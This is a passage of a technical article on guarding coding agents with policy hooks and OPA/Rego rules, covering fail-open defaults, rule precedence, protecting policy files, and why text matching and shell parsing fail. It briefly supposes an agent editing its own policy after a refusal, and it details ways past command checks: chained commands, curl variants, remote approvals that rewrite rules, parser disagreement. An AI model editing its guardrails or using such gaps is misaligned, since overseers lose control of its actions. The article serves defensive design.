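When a fault is brief, failing closed is less disruptive than "brick" suggests, because the agent can try again. A lasting fault, such as a missing program, does stop work, but somebody notices within minutes and repairs it. If the check fails open, the same fault can leave a team's policy unenforced for weeks.

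The effect of a failed check also depends on which other safeguards remain. When a Claude Code hook crashes, the call still has to pass the built-in rules, and the user may still be asked to approve it. Most of this protection disappears if the user has turned prompts off. agentjail is promoted as the boundary that remains in that situation, where a fail-open default is hard to defend.

Setting `onFailure: "block"` in Claude Code doesn't correct a tool that fails open by design. When agentjail's hook can't reach its background process, it exits with 0, which Claude Code treats as a success. The user has to change this behaviour in the tool itself, as pi-opa-net allows with `PI_OPA_FAIL_MODE=closed`. That setting can't help if pi-opa-net is missing, so a team needs both settings. As a compromise for attended sessions, a hook can catch its own errors and return `"ask"`. The user then decides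 whether to allow the occasional unchecked command, and repeated prompts make a lasting fault obvious.

### How the hook's verdict combines with the agent's own rules

A hook adds to Claude Code's own rules without replacing them. According to Anthropic, its deny and ask rules apply whatever a hook returns, and a hook that exits with 2 stops the call before Claude Code evaluates its rules at all. With ordinary prompting, the combinations come out like this:

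| Claude Code's own rules | Hook gives no decision | Hook returns allow | Hook returns ask | Hook denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | refused | refused | refused | refused |
| Ask | question | question | question | refused |
| Allow | runs | runs | question | refused |
| No matching rule | question, unless read-only | runs | question | refused |

A Rego policy can therefore tighten the built-in rules but can't make an exception to a built-in deny or ask rule. Teams that want exceptions should keep the built-in list short and write the detailed rules in Rego.

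The bottom row shows why "no decision" and "allow" are different replies. Claude Code normally asks the user about an unfamiliar command, but skips the question if a hook returns `"allow"`. agentjail allows every command that its rules don't cover, and according to its test instructions, harmless commands should get an explicit `"allow"`. Connected to Claude Code, that default can remove questions the user would otherwise have been asked, so adding a policy tool could make a cautious setup less strict. A hook meant only to block commands should return no decision on the rest, as the script above does.

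Anthropic also describes the reverse arrangement, in which the user allows all shell commands in the settings and relies on a hook to reject a few. This removes most permission prompts, but it makes the hook the only check on those commands. A mistyped path to the script would let every command run unless the hook has `onFailure` set to `"block"`.

*When Answering Is Administering* reports that Anthropic has fixed the check that enforces this order of precedence three times, after a hook's approval, a hook's question and a hook's rewritten command had each got past a deny rule. One documented exception remains for mods, which are plugins that run inside Claude Code's own process and can answer after the hooks have finished. On a machine with managed settings, which an administrator controls, or with a Team or Enterprise login, a refusal by a hook or a deny rule stands by default. Otherwise,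 a mod that the user has installed can approve the call anyway. An individual developer who relies on a policy hook therefore has to trust every installed mod as much as the policy.

### Keeping the rules out of the agent's reach

A policy stored in files can't reliably restrict a coding agent that can edit those files. The agent doesn't need bad intentions to change the policy. After a refusal, a model trying to finish its task might treat the rule as a bug in the project and fix it. Claude Code normally picks up saved changes to its hook settings immediately, so such an edit could take effect in the same session.

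The Rego files need protection, and so do the hook script, the OPA program, the data the rules use, and the settings entry that registers the hook. Anyone who can change any of these can change the verdict.

Rules can protect some of this. By default, agentjail denies access to its own folder, and Anthropic publishes an example hook that checks each edit's target against a list of protected files and exits with code 2 on a match. Claude Code also asks before writing to its settings folder, except in the mode that skips permission prompts. It can run a hook when a settings file changes during a session, and that hook can keep the change from taking effect. All of these protections depend on recognizing the attempt, but a script the agent runs may write to a file that the command doesn't name, and Anthropic notes that file rules don't apply to programs that open files themselves.

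File ownership protects the rules more firmly. If another user account owns the rule files and the agent's account can only read them, the operating system blocks any write the agent attempts. OPA can run as a server under that other account. For Claude Code, an administrator can put the hook in managed settings, where user and project settings can't turn it off, and can block all hooks defined elsewhere. The agent can then propose a rule change but can't install it.

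Developers often let a phone app, a plugin or a company's approval service answer permission prompts for them. Such a remote service can threaten the rules even if it has no access to the files. *When Answering Is Administering* showed in November 2026 that if a reply can also carry a rule change, a service allowed to answer prompts may also be able to change the policy. The agent software still checks each command against the current rules, but a reply may have removed the restriction that would have blocked it. Most of the ten agent systems in the study were designed in a way that allowed this. Of 70 tools that relay prompts to a person elsewhere, five let the remote side write its own rule changes, while 37 passed on only a decision.

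The proposed remedy checks every rule change at the one step through which all replies pass. If the software has no record of who wrote each rule, it should accept only changes that leave everything previously denied still denied. If it has that record, it can also let each party lift restrictions that that party alone imposed. A prototype of this check preserved the user's restrictions in every attack the researchers tried and in 20,000 random runs on a model of the settings. The check would inconvenience few people, since only two of the 2,227 plugins they examined sent rule changes.

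Such replies change the agent's built-in rules and permission mode, but not Rego rules kept in separate files. This is a good reason to keep the most important refusals in the policy engine. The advantage lasts only while the engine's data is also kept separate. If a team builds an approval service that saves each "always allow" into the data that OPA reads, replies can change the engine's decisions too, and the team needs the same check on what the service may write.

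pi-opa-net has a deliberate way around its rules, in the form of keys that exempt a trusted agent from particular refusals. The tool applies them after OPA has returned its decision, so reading the Rego file alone doesn't reveal who is exempt. It does record every use. But a key shows which agent made the request, and prompt injection can steer a trusted agent as well as any other. Keys that expire, which pi-opa-net supports, at least limit how long an attacker could benefit.

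## Why is matching a command as text unreliable?

The simplest published Rego rules for agents search the command for a forbidden string. agentjail's *Rule recipes* includes one that refuses the usual command for deleting a folder and everything in it. In current Rego syntax it looks like this:

```rego
deny contains "rm -rf is not allowed" if {
    input.tool_name == "Bash"
    contains(input.tool_input.command, "rm -rf")
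}
```

The second `contains` is an ordinary function, unrelated to the keyword on the first line. It returns true if the command includes the string anywhere.

A milder string shows how such a rule goes wrong. Suppose a team's release pipeline starts whenever someone pushes a version tag, so the team doesn't want agents to push tags. It copies the rule and searches for `git push --tags` instead:

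| Command | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `git push --tags origin` | pushes the tags to the server called origin | refused |
| `git push origin --tags` | does the same | passes |
| `grep -r "git push --tags" docs` | searches the documentation for the phrase | refused |
| `echo "Never run git push --tags"` | prints a sentence | refused |

Only the first verdict is right. Searching for `git push` and `--tags` separately would catch the second command, as agentjail's recipe for forced pushes does with `git push` and `--force`. But the two strings could then come from different commands, so the rule would also refuse `git push && git fetch --tags`, which pushes the current branch and then downloads tags.

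Matching short strings causes more false alarms. One agentjail recipe matches `| sh` to stop an agent from feeding downloaded text straight into a shell. It also blocks `cat names.txt | shuf`, which shuffles a list of names. Another recipe, meant to protect `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords, also blocks `grep -r process.env src`, a routine search in a JavaScript project.

### The same characters in different roles

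A string doesn't mark the boundaries between program, argument and quoted text. In `git push --tags origin`, the forbidden string `git push --tags` covers the program name and two arguments. In the `grep` command, the same characters are quoted, so they form a single argument. The rule compares only the characters, so it matches both commands.

The same operation can also be written in many ways. `ls -lah` lists files with three options, which can go in any of six orders. Each order can be grouped in four ways, because adjacent options can be joined or written separately, as in `ls -l -ah`. That makes 24 ways to write one harmless command, before counting extra spaces or long option names such as `--all`.

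Regular expressions, which describe a pattern of characters instead of a fixed string, avoid some of these errors. Zed's *Tool Permissions* explains how the code editor's agent uses them for terminal commands. In the pattern `\brm\b`, each `\b` marks the edge of a word, so the pattern matches `rm` but not `storm`. Similarly, `\s+` matches one or more spaces. However, a hyphen also separates words, so `\brm\b` matches `docker run --rm alpine date`, which prints the date from a temporary container.

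A regular expression can skip a simple quoted phrase, but a quoted phrase in a shell command can contain a substitution, which can contain more quotes, and so on to any depth. Classical regular expressions can't follow unlimited nesting, just as they can't check whether the brackets in a formula balance.

Zed warns that a typo in a deny pattern blocks legitimate actions, and provides a tool for testing patterns. A typo can just as easily make the pattern match nothing, which is as hard to notice as a misspelt field name in a `deny` rule.

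### What a prefix or wildcard grants

Many allow rules compare only the beginning of the command. In Rego, a rule of this kind takes one line:

```rego
allow if startswith(input.tool_input.command, "npm test")
```

This also approves `npm test && npm publish`. The rule checks eight characters and accepts whatever follows them.

Wildcard rules have the same weakness if the software applies them to the whole line. In Claude Code's rules, `*` stands for any text, including spaces, so the words before it do most of the limiting:

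| Pattern | Commands it covers |
|---|---|
| `git log *` | `git log`, with or without arguments |
| `git *` | every git command |
| `git * main` | any git command ending in `main`, including a merge or a push |
| `ls *` | `ls`, with or without arguments |
| `ls*` | the same, plus `lsof`, a different program |

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* included `git * main` as an ordinary example, next to a rule denying pushes. Claude Code now warns at startup about allow rules with a wildcard before the subcommand, which determines what git does.

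When a user permanently approves a command, the software often chooses which pattern to save. If the command is `npm test`, Claude Code saves `npm test *`, which covers the same command with any arguments. OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 entries, generated by a language model, that lists how many words to keep for each program. According to *Harness Engineering*, the number is two for `git` and three for `npm run`, so approving one commit saves `git commit *` rather than `git *`. If an entry's number were one too low, the saved pattern would allow far more than the user intended. Even a well-chosen prefix covers every option of its subcommand, including any that do more than the name suggests.

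An approved prefix shouldn't cover a second command joined to the first, because the person who approved `npm test` never considered `npm publish`. Claude Code therefore splits the line at `&&`, `||`, `;`, pipes, `&` and line breaks before it applies its rules. Each part needs its own approval, and a deny rule that matches any part blocks the whole line. If the user permanently approves a joined command, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Visual Studio Code also checks each part, and according to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, approving a prefix covers other arguments but "not unrelated commands".

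Deny rules also require splitting the line into separate commands. PraisonAI, a framework for building agents, used to match each deny rule against the whole line. A rule against one program blocked lines that began with that program but missed it after `&&`, a semicolon or a pipe. PraisonAI now checks each command separately.

Splitting the text at every operator doesn't work either. In `grep "&&" notes.txt`, the `&&` is quoted search text, and splitting there would leave two meaningless fragments. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that a command should run without user approval only if the checker interprets it exactly as the shell will, which requires a parser.

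### Restricting curl to one site

Patterns that try to limit a command's arguments are "fragile", according to Anthropic. Its example is an allow rule for curl, a program that fetches data from web addresses. The rule, `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, is supposed to permit requests to GitHub and nowhere else. It fails to recognize several requests that do go to GitHub:

| Difference | Example |
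|---|---|
| An option comes before the address | `curl -X GET http://github.com/...` |
| The address uses the encrypted protocol | `curl https://github.com/...` |
| A short link redirects to GitHub | `curl -L http://short.example.com/xyz` |
| A variable holds the address | `URL=http://github.com && curl $URL` |

The version from May also listed an extra space after `curl`. By Anthropic's description of wildcards, the rule would even miss `curl http://github.com/about`, because the space before the `*` is part of the pattern.

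Each miss only leads to a question because this is an allow rule, but in a deny rule written the same way, it could let a request through. The allow rule also has a more serious fault, which is that it allows too much. Its wildcard accepts anything after the GitHub address, and curl can fetch several addresses in one command, so an approved command could also contact another site.

Parsing the command would fix only some of these problems. A parser can find the URL wherever it appears among the options, and it can follow a variable set on the same line. The rule's author can add HTTPS to the pattern. But no analysis of the text can show where a shortened link leads, because only the server that answers the request has that information.

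agentjail's recipe for curl takes the opposite approach and denies any command that contains `curl` unless it also contains the company's own host name. The exception has the same flaw as a substring deny rule, since the host name counts wherever it appears in the command, even if curl isn't contacting that host.

Anthropic suggests denying curl and similar programs in the shell and having the agent fetch web pages with Claude Code's tool for that purpose. The tool receives the address in a separate field, so a rule can compare the host name directly. Wildcards are also safer there. The `*` in `WebFetch(domain:example.*)` can't extend past a dot, so the rule accepts `example.org` but not a longer name that an attacker could register. Anthropic also recommends a hook that checks the addresses in shell commands. It advises adding the sandbox's network restrictions where the limit has to hold,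 because a deny rule can miss the same program started in another way.

### The same warnings in sudo

Sudo's rules have the same problem. The user's shell splits the command into arguments before sudo receives it, but sudo then joins them into one string to compare them with its rules, according to the sudoers manual published by Debian. A wildcard can therefore match text that spans more than one argument.

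The manual's example is a rule that lets operators print log files:

```text
%operator ALL = /bin/cat /var/log/messages*
```

The administrator wants to include older logs such as `messages.1`. The `*` also matches a space and a second file name, so an operator can print any file on the machine, including the one that holds everyone's scrambled passwords. The manual recommends a regular expression that excludes spaces:

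```text
%operator ALL = /bin/cat ^/var/log/messages[^[:space:]]*$
```

Sudo added regular expressions in version 1.9.10. The post introducing them (Sudo, 2022) includes a stricter pattern for log files, `^/var/log/[a-zA-Z0-9]+$`, which allows only letters and digits in the file name. This prevents a user from using dots and slashes to reach files outside the log folder, but it would also reject `messages.1`. According to the post, regular expressions are hard to debug, and an author may not understand one the next day.

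A similar pattern in JetBrains' coding agent Junie, `^\Qgit diff \E\S+$`, allows `git diff` followed by one argument without spaces. If a shell will run the command, excluding spaces isn't enough, because the shell recognizes operators with no spaces around them. The software has to split the line before matching, or the pattern has to list the characters it accepts.

Exclusions in sudo rules fail just as easily. Another rule in the 2022 post let a user change anyone's password, with an exception for the exact command that changes root's. The user could still lock or unlock the root account by adding an option after the name, because the longer command no longer matched the exception. The manual's broader warning against subtracting commands from a general permission predates its current edition. Long (2002) asked sudo's mailing list about a security document that gave the same advice for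 the same reason.

The developers of sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo in Rust, forbid wildcards in arguments and call them "usually a sign of mis-configuration" in its *SUDOERS(5)* manual page. The sudo-rs README describes a rule for deleting text files that, in the original sudo, would also let an operator delete everyone's home folders.

An Ubuntu user, pabouk (2026), objected in the bug report *Merge from upstream "Add error messages on wildcards and accept a 'final' wildcard"* that this strictness forced administrators to allow far more than they needed, especially for programs with many subcommands. By then the developers had agreed to a compromise, which they released in sudo-rs' *Version 0.2.13*. It accepts a `*` that stands alone as the last argument, where it means any further arguments, and reports an error for a `*` anywhere else. Ubuntu's package included the change by 27 March 2026,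 according to Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker. The permitted form is nearly the one Anthropic recommends for Claude Code, with fixed words first and a single wildcard at the end.

The sudoers manual also suggests handling anything non-trivial in a separate script rather than in the rule file. Command checkers that parse a command before applying rules take a similar approach.

### What text matching can still do

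Comparing the whole command with an approved one avoids most of these problems:

```rego
approved := {"npm test", "npm run build", "git status"}

allow if {
    input.tool_name == "Bash"
    input.tool_input.command in approved
}
```

An exact-match rule doesn't have to parse a command's arguments or quotes, because a person has already reviewed the exact text. Salesforce describes exact matching as the safer of the two methods its coding agent offers. But the program behind an approved command can still change. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script the project defines, and an agent may be able to edit that script.

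Exact rules mainly cause extra approval prompts. In the forum thread *Terminal allow list doesn't work?*, a user of Google's coding agent Antigravity had approved the build tool Gradle but still had to confirm its commands. According to the thread, the agent started Gradle in different ways, and each needed its own entry. Claude Code reads every `*` in a rule as a wildcard, so a user can't approve only the exact text of a command that contains `*`.

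Text rules also work as reminders, because a command run by mistake is usually written in its common form. Lecture slides from UT Austin call deny patterns on command text "guardrails against accidents", and Microsoft describes automatic approval of terminal commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

When a rule is meant as a reminder, `ask` is often a better verdict than `deny`. Visual Studio Code's text rules work this way. One of Microsoft's examples requires approval for any command that contains the word "dangerous", but doesn't block it. If the rule about tags returned `ask`, it would still interrupt a search of the documentation, but the user could approve the search.

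## How is a shell command parsed into a syntax tree?

A parser first divides the command text into tokens, which are roughly the words and punctuation marks of the shell language. It then groups the tokens according to the shell's grammar, and the result is a syntax tree. This command contains most of what a permission check has to deal with:

```sh
cd docs && grep -rl "Copyright $(date +%Y)" . | sort > ../current.txt
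```

It moves to the `docs` folder, finds the files that contain this year's copyright line, sorts their names and saves the list one folder up. Shell tokens are either words or operators, and this line has eleven:

```text
word      cd
word      docs
operator  &&
word      grep
word      -rl
word      "Copyright $(date +%Y)"
word      .
operator  |
word      sort
operator  >
word      ../current.txt
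```

The quoted phrase is a single word, even though it contains spaces and another command. In most programming languages a closing quote ends the token, but in shell it doesn't. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) gives the example of `BAR='foo'"ba"r`, which would be five tokens by the usual conventions but is one word in shell.

A pipe binds more tightly than `&&`, so the parser puts `grep` and `sort` together in one branch and `cd` in the other:

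```text
list (&&)
├─ command: cd docs
└─ pipeline (|)
   ├─ command: grep -rl "Copyright $(date +%Y)" .
   │  └─ substitution
   │     └─ command: date +%Y
   └─ command: sort
      └─ redirection: > ../current.txt
```

This drawing is simplified. The parser built by Jeannerod and colleagues records every grammar rule it applies, which produces about 25 nodes for a line with only two simple commands. Most permission rules need just the simple commands, which a checker collects by walking through the tree:

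| Program | Arguments | Redirection | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| `cd` | `docs` | | before `&&` |
| `grep` | `-rl`, `Copyright $(date +%Y)`, `.` | | first in the pipeline |
| `date` | `+%Y` | | inside an argument of `grep` |
| `sort` | | `> ../current.txt` | last in the pipeline |

The table shows the second argument of `grep` without its quotes because the shell removes them before it starts the program. A checker also has to remove them before it compares words with its rules, since `"npm"` and `npm` start the same program. The checker can't fill in the year, because that comes from running `date`.

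### From the tree to a verdict

Suppose a policy allows `echo` and `npm test`, refuses `npm publish` and any change to `package.json`, and asks about everything else. A checker that only compares the first words of the line with these rules gets all of the following commands wrong. Each needs one further step after parsing:

| Step | Command | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split at operators | `echo ready && npm publish` | allow | deny |
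| Go into substitutions | `echo "$(npm publish)"` | allow | deny |
| Remove wrappers | `timeout 30 npm test` | ask | allow |
| Remove assignments | `NODE_ENV=test npm test` | ask | allow |
| Record redirections | `echo "{}" > package.json` | allow | deny |

After splitting, the checker evaluates every simple command and applies the strictest verdict to the whole line. Some of these commands may never run. With `||`, for instance, the second command runs only if the first fails. The checker can't determine that in advance, so it has to evaluate both. *longline*, a permission hook for Claude Code, collects the commands from both branches of an `if`, loop bodies, every branch of a `case` statement, and subshells, which are commands in parentheses that run in a separate copy of the shell.

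A plain list of simple commands doesn't record how they are connected, so if the checker passes on only the list, a rule can't check whether `sh` was receiving another program's output. With a tree, a rule can test whether a later stage of a pipeline runs a program named exactly `sh`, which avoids the mistake agentjail's text search makes when it matches `shuf` as `sh`.

#### Wrappers and assignments

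A wrapper is a program that runs another command given in its arguments, as `timeout` does with a time limit. Anthropic's list of wrappers that Claude Code removes before applying its rules includes `timeout`, `time`, `nice` and `nohup`. These affect how long a command runs or with what priority, but not what it does. `sudo` is different because `sudo npm test` runs the tests with root's powers, which a person who approved `npm test` didn't approve. The difference doesn't matter for a deny rule, because a forbidden command is still forbidden under `sudo`.

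To remove a wrapper, the checker must separate the wrapper's options from the inner command. In `timeout 30 npm test`, `30` belongs to `timeout`, and the inner command starts at `npm`. Claude Code removes `xargs`, which builds commands from its input, only when `xargs` has no options. Tools such as `npx` and `docker exec` also run their arguments as commands, but they aren't on Claude Code's list of wrappers, and users can't extend that list. In *runok*, another permission hook, users define wrappers with patterns such as `sudo <cmd>`, and the hook removes nested wrappers one at a time.

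Variable assignments before a command need similar care. `NODE_ENV=test` is a routine setting, but an assignment to `PATH` can change which program the shell starts under a familiar name. Claude Code therefore ignores all leading assignments when it checks deny and ask rules, but when it checks allow rules, it ignores only assignments to a few variables that Anthropic considers safe. The same asymmetry makes sense for wrappers. A deny rule may miss a command if the checker removes too little, and an allow rule may approve something nobody reviewed if the checker removes too much.

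The wrapper `bash -c` is harder because its argument is itself a piece of shell text, which the checker has to parse again. This is safe only if the text in the tree is exactly what the inner shell will receive. longline labels every argument for this purpose:

| Argument | What it contains | Can the checker parse it again? |
|---|---|---|
| `'npm test'` | literal text in single quotes | yes |
| `"npm test"` | double quotes with nothing to expand | yes |
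| `"npm $TASK"` | a variable, whose value may be unknown | no |

Escaped characters, substitutions and anything the program can't classify also get the last label.

#### Redirections and the current folder

A redirection can write to a file even if the command before it only prints text. Claude Code checks the target file as if the agent were editing it directly, so an allow rule for `git commit *` covers the command but not writing its output to a file. It does the same for files written by `tee`, which copies its input to a file.

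To find the file, the checker needs the folder the command runs in. In the opening example, `../current.txt` is inside the project because `cd docs` comes first. A checker that ignored `cd` would resolve the path one folder too high and treat the write as outside the project. Here that mistake would only cause an unnecessary question, but in another command it could hide a write to a protected file.

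Parentheses matter here too:

```sh
cd docs && ls > files.txt
(cd docs && ls) > files.txt
```

Both lines contain `cd docs`, `ls` and a redirection to `files.txt`. The first line creates the file in `docs`, but the second creates it in the starting folder because its redirection applies to the whole subshell. Claude Code asks the user when it can't determine the folder for a redirection that follows a `cd`. It also asks when a command changes folder and then runs git, because git may run hooks stored in the new folder.

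Ordinary arguments can name files as well. According to *Harness Engineering*, OpenCode applies its rule about files outside the project by resolving the full paths in the arguments of file-handling commands. To do this, the checker has to identify which of each program's arguments are file names, and the shell's grammar doesn't specify that.

### The parsers in use

Most coding agents use an existing parser. Of the eight agents in *ParseGap*, five use tree-sitter-bash: OpenAI's Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and OpenCode. Roo Code uses a token splitter called shell-quote, Continue has a hand-written parser, and Cline uses text patterns and tokens.

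| Parser | Output | When it can't parse the text |
|---|---|---|
| tree-sitter-bash | a tree with named nodes | still returns a tree, with error nodes in it |
| mvdan/sh | a tree | returns an error |
| bashlex | a tree | raises an exception |
| shell-quote | a flat list of words and operators | usually returns a list anyway |

Tree-sitter is a parsing system for code editors. An editor has to colour a line while someone is still typing it, so Tree-sitter returns a tree for almost any text and marks the parts that don't fit the grammar as error nodes. This is risky in a permission check, because a program that doesn't look for the error nodes may treat a fragment as the whole command. *bashguard*, a command checker for agents, reports an error node as a finding under malformed or obfuscated commands.

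mvdan/sh is a package for the Go language. Its documentation, *Package syntax*, shows a parsing function that returns a tree or an error, and a helper that recognizes errors caused by unfinished input. The calling program chooses which kind of shell to parse for. By July 2026 the choices included Zsh, according to the package's README, *sh* (2026), along with the standard POSIX shell, Bash and mksh. Because OPA is also written in Go, a developer could put this parser and the policy engine in a single program.

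*bashlex* is a Python version of Bash's own parser, mostly translated line by line from C. Unlike the original, it never executes anything. *Parable*, the README of a competing parser, describes bashlex as incomplete and says that it fails on arrays, arithmetic and here-documents (blocks of text that a script passes to a program as input). A competitor's list of faults deserves some caution. A parser that fails with an exception is easier to use safely than one that returns a plausible but wrong tree, because the checker can respond to the exception by asking the user.

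shell-quote doesn't produce a tree. Given `beep || boop > /byte`, it returns this list:

```js
[ 'beep', { op: '||' }, 'boop', { op: '>' }, '/byte' ]
```

With a flat list, the calling program has to determine that `/byte` is a file and not an argument of `boop`. The list also has no natural way to represent a command nested inside a quoted argument. OpenAI used shell-quote in the first version of Codex, which was written in TypeScript. In July 2025 it introduced tree-sitter-bash for this check in the Rust version, citing the richer tree as an advantage.

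GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes a similar lightweight splitter, which finds program names for the permission check in the Copilot SDK. The grammar makes closing quotes optional, and the splitter must return a result for any text without raising an error. To make up for this tolerance, the program that uses the result must refuse any command in which the splitter finds no program name, unless a rule matches the command's exact text. According to the specification, finding a name does not prove that a command is safe.

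Full parsing is fast enough that speed is no reason to choose a splitter instead. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that parses each command with bashlex and then scores its programs, paths and patterns. Without its optional language model, the checker takes an average of 0.34 milliseconds per command.

### Why shell is hard to parse without running it

The shell alternates between parsing and running. It can execute one command before it has parsed the next, and the first can change the meaning of the second. *Morbig* describes the language as "not designed for static parsing", meaning parsing without execution. Jeannerod and colleagues show how far the problem goes with an alias, a user-defined abbreviation that the shell replaces before it parses a command:

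```sh
if ./foo; then
  alias x="ls"
else
  alias x=""
fi
x for i in a b; do echo $i; done
```

If `./foo` fails, `x` expands to nothing and the last line is a loop that prints `a` and `b`. If `./foo` succeeds, the same line starts with `ls for i in a b`, where `for` is a file name, and the `do` after it is a syntax error. A parser would have to know whether an arbitrary program will succeed, which is undecidable in general.

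Aliases are a smaller problem for agents than this suggests, because Bash ignores them by default when it isn't running interactively. But a user's startup files can define functions that replace familiar commands. The checker's parser doesn't load those files, so it may record `npm` as a program when the shell will run a function of that name.

Even without aliases, the meaning of a word depends on its position. `CC=gcc make` sets a variable and then runs `make`, while `make CC=cc` passes the second word to `make` as an argument. Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2018), in *Parsing [S]hell*, have a more extreme example:

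```sh
for do in for do in echo done; do echo $do; done
```

This is a valid loop. The first `for` starts it, the second is one of the words it goes through, and `do` is both a variable name and a keyword. A splitter that looks for keywords without following the grammar would get this wrong.

#### How well a research parser copes

Jeannerod and colleagues wrote their parser, later named Morbig, to check the scripts that install and remove software on Debian, a version of Linux. They copied the grammar rules from the POSIX standard so that others could compare the two. When Morbig reaches a word that might be a keyword, it tries parsing the word as one and goes back if that causes an error. It accepts aliases only at the top level of a script, outside loops, conditions and other structures, because it can follow the definitions there without running the script. Ubuntu's manual page, *morbig*,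 describes the same limit.

Morbig parsed 31,484 of 31,521 scripts, or 99.88 percent. The difficult features were rare, with two uses of `alias` and 42 of `eval`, a command that executes text assembled while the script runs. These results are encouraging for catching an agent's honest mistakes, but much less so for stopping prompt injection, because an attacker can deliberately use `alias` or `eval`.

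The figure also counts only the scripts that Morbig accepted. Jeannerod and colleagues point out that acceptance doesn't show whether the tree is correct. In their slides a year later, Régis-Gianas and Treinen said they did not yet trust their own parser.

#### Expansion

A correct tree still doesn't contain the final arguments. Before the shell starts a program, it expands each word. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, define this process precisely enough to run it as a shell of its own, called Smoosh. They follow the four stages of the POSIX standard:

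1. The shell replaces `~`, variables, command substitutions and arithmetic with their values.
2. It splits the results into separate words where they contain spaces, unless quotes prevent this.
3. It replaces wildcards with the names of matching files.
4. It removes the quotes.

The number of arguments can change along the way. Suppose a folder contains files named `a`, `b` and `c`:

```sh
x="a b"
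ls $x
ls "$x"
```

In the tree, each `ls` has one argument. When the commands run, the first `ls` receives two arguments and lists two files, while the second looks for a single file called `a b` and reports an error. A checker can work this out because the value is set on the line above, but it can't do so if the value comes from the environment or from another program's output.

The shell replaces an unquoted wildcard with the names of matching files in the folder, which someone else may have chosen. If a name begins with a hyphen, the program can read it as an option. Claude Code therefore runs `ls *.ts` without asking for permission, because every option of `ls` is harmless. It asks before running `find`, `sort`, `sed` or `git` with an unquoted wildcard, because these have options that can write files or start programs.

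#### Different shells

Two shells can also follow the POSIX standard and still behave differently. Greenberg and Blatt count 70 places in the relevant parts of the standard where behaviour is "unspecified" and 17 where it is "undefined". They tested seven shells alongside Smoosh and found bugs in four of them, as well as in the standard and its test suite. Smoosh came closest to the standard. One of the test suites exposed a single bug in it, which came from the dash shell's parser, the one large component that Greenberg and Blatt hadn't written themselves.

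dash is what Debian and Ubuntu run under the name `sh`. It doesn't support some common Bash features, such as `[[ -f notes.txt ]]`, which tests whether a file exists. Bash recognizes `[[` as part of its grammar, but dash looks for a program with that name. A checker that parses for Bash and then hands the text to `sh` has therefore used the wrong grammar on those systems. The parser in mvdan/sh takes the shell variant as a setting, which helps only if the setting matches the shell that will run the command.

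Some researchers conclude that tools should analyse shell scripts during execution, when the values are available. Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) disagree and propose combining several techniques so that shell scripts can be analysed before they run, as programs in mainstream languages can. A permission check has to run before the command does, but it can prompt for approval when it can't analyse a command.

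### Accepting only known node types

The safest way to use a parser is to list the node types the checker handles and return `ask` if the tree contains any other type. *agent-code-lib*, a library for building agents, instead searches the tree for commands, assignments, substitutions and redirections. It records these even inside a node of an unrecognized type, but it doesn't record the unrecognized node itself. If a new version of the grammar adds a node type, a checker with a fixed list will return `ask` more often, while *agent-code-lib* will still find the ordinary commands inside the new node but won't report that part of the line was unrecognized.

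Codex follows the first design. Its source code lists eleven types of node that a command may contain:

| Group | Accepted node types |
|---|---|
| Structure | `program`, `list`, `pipeline`, `command`, `command_name` |
| Words | `word`, `number`, `string`, `string_content`, `raw_string`, `concatenation` |

The only allowed operators are `&&`, `||`, `;` and `|`. The function first checks the tree for errors and stops if it finds one. It then visits every node and stops at the first one whose type isn't on the list. It accepts quoted arguments, but the program name must be a plain word. If all the checks pass, it returns the commands as lists of words in their original order.

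According to OpenAI's *Rules*, Codex splits a line into separate commands only if it consists of plain words joined by those four operators. If the line contains a redirection, substitution, variable, wildcard or loop, Codex doesn't try to interpret it and applies the rules to the whole text as one call to the shell. The effect of most of these features depends on expansion, so the restriction removes much of the difficulty described above.

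The command at the start of this section has both a substitution and a redirection, so Codex wouldn't split it. Rules that allow `cd`, `grep` and `sort` wouldn't approve it either. Here is how a few simpler commands fare:

| Command | Split? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `cd docs && ls` | yes | plain words and an accepted operator |
| `grep "TODO" notes.txt \| sort` | yes | the quoted text has nothing to expand |
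| `ls *.md` | no | wildcard |
| `sort names.txt > sorted.txt` | no | redirection |

Leaving a command unsplit is safe for allow rules, because a rule for a single program no longer matches it. But deny rules also miss any program inside the unsplit command, so the policy needs a separate, cautious verdict for these commands. If they get a default of `allow` instead, they can run programs that a deny rule would have blocked. In Codex, an allow rule lets a command run outside the sandbox, so a command that matches no rule at least doesn't get that permission automatically.

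longline accepts more of the language, including loops, substitutions and redirections. Text that it can't convert becomes a node of the type `Opaque`, which holds the original characters. When longline collects the simple commands, it keeps the opaque parts in the list. This is useful for a policy, because a rule that requires every item in the list to be a permitted command will fail if one of them is opaque. The user can then approve a long command or refuse it, with the uninterpreted part still visible.

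Checkers respond differently when a parse fails. Claude Code asks the user when it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. CARE refuses a command it can't parse only if the text contains words associated with high risk. This spares users some interruptions over odd but harmless commands, but it relies on text matching when the command's structure is unknown, which is when text matching is least reliable. `ask` seems the better response when a person is present, and `deny` when nobody is.

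A strict list of accepted syntax makes agents ask users more questions, and developers tend to respond by extending the list. OpenAI added `concatenation`, for words made of several joined pieces, in December 2025, and separate handling for some here-documents in February 2026. The same problem motivated runok's developers. In one of their examples, Claude Code asked about a permitted `git log` because the agent had put a comment on the line above. A parser can safely discard comments, so accepting them is a clear gain. Other additions involve more complicated grammar, and each needs tests that compare the commands the checker lists with those the shell runs.

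The checker and the shell can still interpret the same text differently, a problem called parser disagreement. The list of node types protects against constructs that the parser recognizes as unfamiliar, and the error check protects against text that it recognizes as malformed, but neither helps if the parser produces a wrong tree with no errors and only accepted nodes. *ParseGap* has measured such disagreements in agents in production use. Parable's developers test their parser against the tree that Bash builds and still report a few differences. Better parsers and more tests can make disagreements rarer, but the shell will interpret the command a second time unless the software runs the parsed form directly.

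## What does a Rego policy over parsed commands look like?

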